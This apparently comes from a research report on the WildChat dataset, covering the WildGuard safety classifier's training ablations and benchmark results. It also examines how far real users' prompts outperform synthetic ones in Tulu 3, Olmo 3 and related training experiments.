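Surprisingly, WildGuard does better on ToxicChat when trained without the synthetic vanilla prompts. The benign ones are designed to resemble harmful requests, whereas most real requests are ordinary questions about things like code. About 87% of ToxicChat's prompts are benign, so an oversensitive classifier would raise many false alarms. The 944 benign messages from real users may correct for this. But the annotators' prompts include 6,000 ordinary requests for help, and removing those didn't lower the ToxicChat score, so this can't be the whole explanation.

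Removing the adversarial prompts from the training data lowers WildGuard's score on the adversarial part of WildGuardTest from 85.5 to 77.1. Removing them makes no real difference on ToxicChat, but only 91 of that benchmark's 2,853 prompts are adversarial, so it is a poor test of whether users' tactics help.

### The labels on the real prompts

The real prompts have the least reliable labels in the training data. The team used GPT-4 to check the labels for most of the synthetic data with replies. They compared 500 of GPT-4's labels with human judgements and found 92% agreement on whether prompts were harmful. The team did not check the in-the-wild prompts this way. Those labels come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores only 12.1 on WildGuardTest's prompts.

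The labels are probably better than that score suggests, because WildGuardTest covers misinformation, privacy and copyright, while the moderation tool concentrates on categories such as sex, hate, violence and self-harm. On OpenAI's own test of those categories, the tool scores 79.0, higher than both GPT-4 and WildGuard. But it scores only 25.4 on ToxicChat, so it is unreliable on real chats too.

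The 944 harmful labels are therefore probably mostly right but narrow in subject, since most of what the tool flags in WildChat is sexual. The 944 benign prompts probably include some harmful ones that the tool missed, but not many, because most chat messages are harmless. Better labels might make the real prompts more useful than the ablation suggests.

### The fall from 79.8% to 2.4%

WildGuard's best-known result comes from using it to filter a chatbot, Tulu-2-DPO-7B. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt or reply, the system refused. Attack success fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of benign prompts rose from 0% to 0.4%. Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier reduced attack success only to 53.1%. Aegis-Guard-Defensive, a stricter filter, reduced it to 12.4% but refused 16% of benign prompts.

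The 2,000 harmful prompts in this test came from WildJailbreak's evaluation set, and WildTeaming also produced nearly half of WildGuard's training data. The team took the underlying requests from HarmBench and kept them separate from WildJailbreak's training requests, but WildGuard had seen similar disguises in training, an advantage the competing classifiers lacked. The team had also kept only prompts that worked on at least one of several weaker models, which helps explain the high starting rate. The 2.4% is a fair estimate of how well WildGuard blocks WildTeaming's jailbreaks, but WildGuard would probably do worse against a person trying something new.

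### Comparisons with newer classifiers

Newer classifiers have somewhat higher F1 scores than WildGuard. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports F1 scores on the WildGuard benchmark of 77.2 for WildGuard, 82.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and 85.5 for ReasoningShield, a model less than half WildGuard's size. WildGuard still has higher accuracy than Qwen3Guard (81.3% against 79.0%), which suggests that Qwen3Guard catches more harmful material but raises more false alarms.

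*RealGuard* (2026) compares classifiers across several benchmarks, weighting each by its size:

| Classifier | Harmful prompts, F1 | Refusals, F1 | Harmful replies, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.9 | 89.6 | 81.4 |
| WildGuard | 77.8 | 89.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.8 | Not reported | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.5 | Not reported | 64.4 |

WildGuard's main weakness here is that it misses harmful replies. It detects 72.3% of them, compared with 86.3% for Roblox Guard. That is still respectable for a 2024 model and well ahead of two later versions of Meta's classifier.

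Small differences in these scores don't mean much, because developers define harm differently. *CourtGuard* (2026) found that reducing WildGuard's three labels to a single "safe" or "unsafe" verdict loses information. For example, a reply may begin with a refusal and then give harmful help. Qwen3Guard has a third category, "controversial", according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), so anyone comparing it with WildGuard has to decide whether "controversial" counts as harmful. Even the people who labelled WildGuardTest agreed only moderately about which prompts and replies were harmful.

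WildGuardMix has also become training data for other classifiers. *PolyGuard* (2025), a moderation tool for 17 languages, draws on it as well as on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M directly. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), which tests classifiers in Polish, most of PolyGuard's data comes from WildGuardMix, and PolyGuard relies heavily on machine translation. Much of PolyGuard's non-English training data on harmful requests is therefore probably translated from prompts that a model wrote in English, even though nearly half of WildChat is not in English.

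## Do real users' prompts make better training data than synthetic ones?

Real users' prompts are useful for training chatbots, but the main experiments don't show that they are better than good synthetic prompts. WildChat supplied both the users' prompts and the GPT models' answers, and most experiments change both at once. If a model trained on WildChat does well, either could be the reason.

### The first tests

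The earliest evidence comes from the WildChat paper. Its coverage test suggested that WildChat covers most of what the smaller datasets contain. The test left out the answers, so it measured the range of WildChat's prompts but not their value for training a chatbot.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a chatbot, WildLlama, from Llama-2 7B on the conversations collected up to 16 July 2023. They copied the training settings of Vicuna, an earlier open chatbot, and compared the two on MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups that GPT-4 grades out of ten. WildLlama scored 6.35, Vicuna 6.13 and Meta's own chat version of Llama-2 6.26. GPT-3.5 scored much higher, at 7.94. WildLlama beat Meta's model on the opening questions but trailed it on the follow-ups, 5.90 to 6.12.

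This was a respectable result for unfiltered chat logs. But Vicuna's training data came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, so both models were trained on real users' prompts. The comparison can't show whether synthetic prompts would have done worse.

### WildChat in the Tulu 3 mixture

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes an instruction-tuning mixture of 939,344 examples. Its 100,000 WildChat conversations come from the 241,307 available with GPT-4 answers, and most of its safety data comes from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. The team used WildChat instead of ShareGPT because ShareGPT's users had not agreed to have their conversations used for training. They kept GPT-4's answers to the WildChat prompts, but used GPT-4o to write new answers for WildGuardMix because the originals came from a weaker model.

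The team also removed training examples that overlapped with their tests. They counted a test question as overlapping if more than half of its tokens fell within eight-token runs that also appeared in a single training example. This removed 5.4% of the conversations in the WildChat subset, compared with 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 0.7% of WildJailbreak. WildChat's overlaps were with the safety tests, probably because users had pasted in the same jailbreak templates that the tests use.

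To see what each part of the mixture contributed, the team retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without that part. The "persona" data in the last column is synthetic. To make it, the team gave a model a short description of an imaginary person, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a maths problem, coding problem or precise instruction to match the description.

| Test | Full mixture | Without WildChat | Without safety data | Without persona data |
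|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 7.5 | 12.4 | 13.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 53.6 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 95.2 | 74.7 | 93.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 29.3 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.8 | 45.2 | 45.5 | 48.9 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 67.9 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
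| DROP (reading) | 61.3 | 59.3 | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 31.5 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 81.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 79.0 |
| Average | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.6 |

Removing WildChat from the training mixture lowers ten of the twelve scores. The average falls by 1.2 points, a small drop but probably not due to chance, since five runs on the full mixture with different random seeds all averaged between 59.8 and 60.1. The largest loss is on AlpacaEval, where the score drops by about two fifths. Safety improves slightly, perhaps because GPT-4 had complied with some of the WildChat users' riskier requests.

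Lambert and colleagues conclude that diverse real-world data is important, but their experiment supports the value of diversity better than the value of real-world data. WildChat makes up 86% of the mixture's general-purpose examples, so removing it leaves the model with little ordinary conversation of any kind. Removing it also takes out 100,000 of GPT-4's answers and shrinks the mixture, and the team found that models trained on smaller versions of the mixture did worse on average. A fairer test would have replaced WildChat with 100,000 synthetic chat prompts answered by GPT-4.

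The synthetic persona data helps mainly with following precise instructions. Without it, the IFEval score falls by 19.2 points. This gain is narrow, because the team generated the prompts for this skill from the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests. The paper also reports that removing the persona data hurts GSM8K, but the published score rises slightly, from 76.2 to 76.8.

Removing the safety data lowers the safety score by 18.4 points and has little effect on most other scores. The safety data also includes about 11,000 examples from a third dataset, CoCoNot, so WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix may not account for the whole difference. Nearly all the prompts in those two datasets are synthetic, so this is a success for synthetic prompts, though many of them use jailbreak tactics taken from real users.

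### WildChat in the preference data

After instruction tuning, Tulu 3 went through preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. Prompts from sources labelled as WildChat account for 27,999 of the 271,409 pairs for the 8B model (10%) and 110,782 of the 334,302 for the 70B model (33%). The true shares may be higher, because both mixtures also reuse prompts from the instruction-tuning stage, which included WildChat prompts too.

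For each prompt, the team collected answers from four models rather than using the old ChatGPT answers. GPT-4o rated the four models' answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The highest-rated answer became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one.

Adding WildChat prompts to otherwise similar preference mixtures generally improved the average score, but by less than half a point. Another experiment gives a better reason to collect many prompts. Expanding a different preference dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing up more answers to the same prompts hardly changed average performance, but adding new prompts improved it. WildChat is an easy source of distinct prompts, although a language model can also produce them in bulk.

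### Olmo 3: old prompts, new answers

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later family of open models from Ai2, including a "Think" model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. WildChat's original answers don't include this kind of reasoning, so the team kept the users' prompts and had DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, write new reasoning and answers.

The instruction-tuning mixture for the 32-billion-parameter Think model includes 76,209 WildChat prompts, about 3% of its 2.25 million examples, along with 40,002 prompts from WildJailbreak and 36,673 from WildGuardMix. The mixture for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, includes 302,406 WildChat prompts. WildChat is also the largest source in the Think model's preference data, with 40,701 of 200,000 prompts. The preferred answers in that data come from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected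 ones from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of the size.

The team removed or thinned out real WildChat prompts that didn't suit the model, such as requests for images and the many messages that were only greetings. They report that this improved the model's behaviour on an informal set of their own questions.

Replacing the answers is harder in long conversations, because a user's second message responds to the first answer. If someone complains that the chatbot has repeated a faulty formula, and the new first answer contains a correct one, the complaint no longer makes sense. Many WildChat conversations have more than one turn, so this could affect much of the data.

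Olmo 3's developers also ran a test that comes close to comparing equal amounts of real and synthetic prompts. They started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time. One category combined WildChat with a few thousand prompts that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant. Another consisted of synthetic persona prompts with precise instructions.

| Added to the base mixture | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU | HumanEval | Average of nine tests |
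|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0 | 35.7 | 52.4 | 35.4 | 39.2 |
| WildChat and OpenAssistant | 38.5 | 48.8 | 58.3 | 28.7 | 44.2 |
| Synthetic persona prompts | 34.2 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 25.0 | 45.9 |

The synthetic prompts have the higher average, but only because of IFEval, the test they imitate. Without IFEval, the human-written prompts lead narrowly, by 43.6 to 42.9. The answers to the synthetic prompts also came from another model, QwQ-32B, and the team kept only those that a program had confirmed to follow the instructions. This checking is easy with synthetic prompts because their writer can choose requirements that a program can verify. Most real requests, such as one for a better cover letter, can't be checked this way.

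### How much the answers matter

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) kept WildChat's prompts and replaced the answers. They had 54 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 104 billion parameters, each answer the prompts in more than a million WildChat conversations. Generating the answers took about two months and 10,000 hours on H100 chips. They then trained copies of Llama-3.1 8B, each on 250,000 conversations with answers from a different model.

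| Model that wrote the answers | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.0 | 6.86 | 37 | 30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 25.1 | 6.05 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9 | 6.23 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1 | 6.26 | 38 | 33 |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.3 | 6.03 | 29 | 30 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 13.4 | 6.05 | 28 | 32 |

Changing the model that answers the prompts can triple the AlpacaEval score, even when the prompts come from the same source. The largest of the six answering models produced the worst result on that test, so size is a poor basis for choosing one. Mixing answers from several models didn't help, as the results were about the average of those from each model's answers alone. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, hardly changed, so the answers mostly affected the trained model's chat quality rather than its knowledge.

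Some of Qwen's advantage may come from a style that graders like. Across 80 MT-Bench turns, the model trained on Qwen2.5-72B's answers used bold text 808 times, while the one trained on Llama-3.3-70B's used it 331 times. Each closely matched its teacher's style. Language models grade both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and the grader's comments favoured answers that looked comprehensive and clear.

As Feuer and Hegde increased the training data from 100,000 to 500,000 conversations, the benefit from WildChat's original GPT answers tapered off fairly quickly, while the benefit from three newer models' answers kept growing. This is good evidence for replacing the original answers, as Olmo 3's developers later did. It also means that early tests such as WildLlama probably underestimated the value of WildChat's prompts.

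Feuer and Hegde used these results to build a mixture called Re-Wild. It has 246,750 WildChat conversations with answers from Qwen2.5-72B, 99,800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training material and 20,000 of Tulu 3's synthetic algebra problems. Re-Wild has about 40% as many examples as Tulu 3's mixture, but training on it produced a higher average score across nine tests. Those tests don't cover coding or safety, which together make up more than a quarter of Tulu 3's examples. The two mixtures also differ in their prompts, answers and subjects, so the comparison doesn't show whether real prompts caused the higher score.

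### Changing only the prompts

Reinforcement learning tests prompts more cleanly because it doesn't need stored answers. The model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama-3.1 8B this way on three sources of prompts, keeping the scoring model and the method the same.

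The first source was about 7,500 WildChat prompts from Tulu 3 that GPT-4 had picked out because they contain specific constraints. The second was UltraFeedback, a popular preference-tuning dataset, and the third was a random sample of the full Tulu 3 mixture.

| Prompts | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2 | MMLU-Redux | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, with constraints | 38.1 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 61.7 | 42.1 |
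| UltraFeedback | 35.5 | 47.3 | 13.8 | 50.7 | 39.2 |
| Tulu 3, random sample | 22.2 | 42.7 | 11.5 | 59.5 | 37.1 |

Models trained on WildChat's prompts scored highest on all three chat tests. WildBench's tasks come from the same users, which could have given these models an unfair advantage on that test, but their lead over models trained on UltraFeedback is larger on AlpacaEval than on WildBench. This is the best evidence here that the prompts themselves matter.

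Comparing UltraFeedback with Tulu 3's mixture does not separate the effect of real prompts from that of synthetic ones. UltraFeedback blends older datasets and originally included prompts from ShareGPT's users, while Tulu 3's mixture is about a tenth WildChat. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the result to the prompts' difficulty and subject. UltraFeedback's prompts are fairly simple, and much of the Tulu 3 sample is mathematics or jailbreaks. A model could presumably write hard, conversational prompts if asked.

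A comparison in *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) also suggests that a prompt's origin isn't decisive. Llama-3 8B scored 14.6 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on WildChat and 6.2 when trained instead on UltraChat, whose conversations are synthetic. But training it instead on Chatbot Arena conversations, which also come from real users, gave a score of only 5.2. The datasets differ in their answers as well as their prompts, and Feuer and Hegde's results show that answers alone can produce gaps of this size.

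### Are real prompts more varied?

WildChat's raw prompts are less varied than the usual argument for real prompts suggests. That argument is that people ask for things a model wouldn't think of, whereas models tend to repeat themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that WildChat contains large sets of nearly identical automated requests, including some from image-generation and data-labelling bots. The researchers grouped prompts that shared their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group.

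Synthetic data has also improved. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that an even sample of WildChat's users wasn't necessarily more diverse than recent synthetic datasets, but that WildChat was large enough for the researchers to select a more diverse subset. They were studying how chatbots adapt to individual users and didn't train models to compare the results. Still, their finding fits what happened with Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, whose developers got useful training data by selecting and filtering WildChat conversations.
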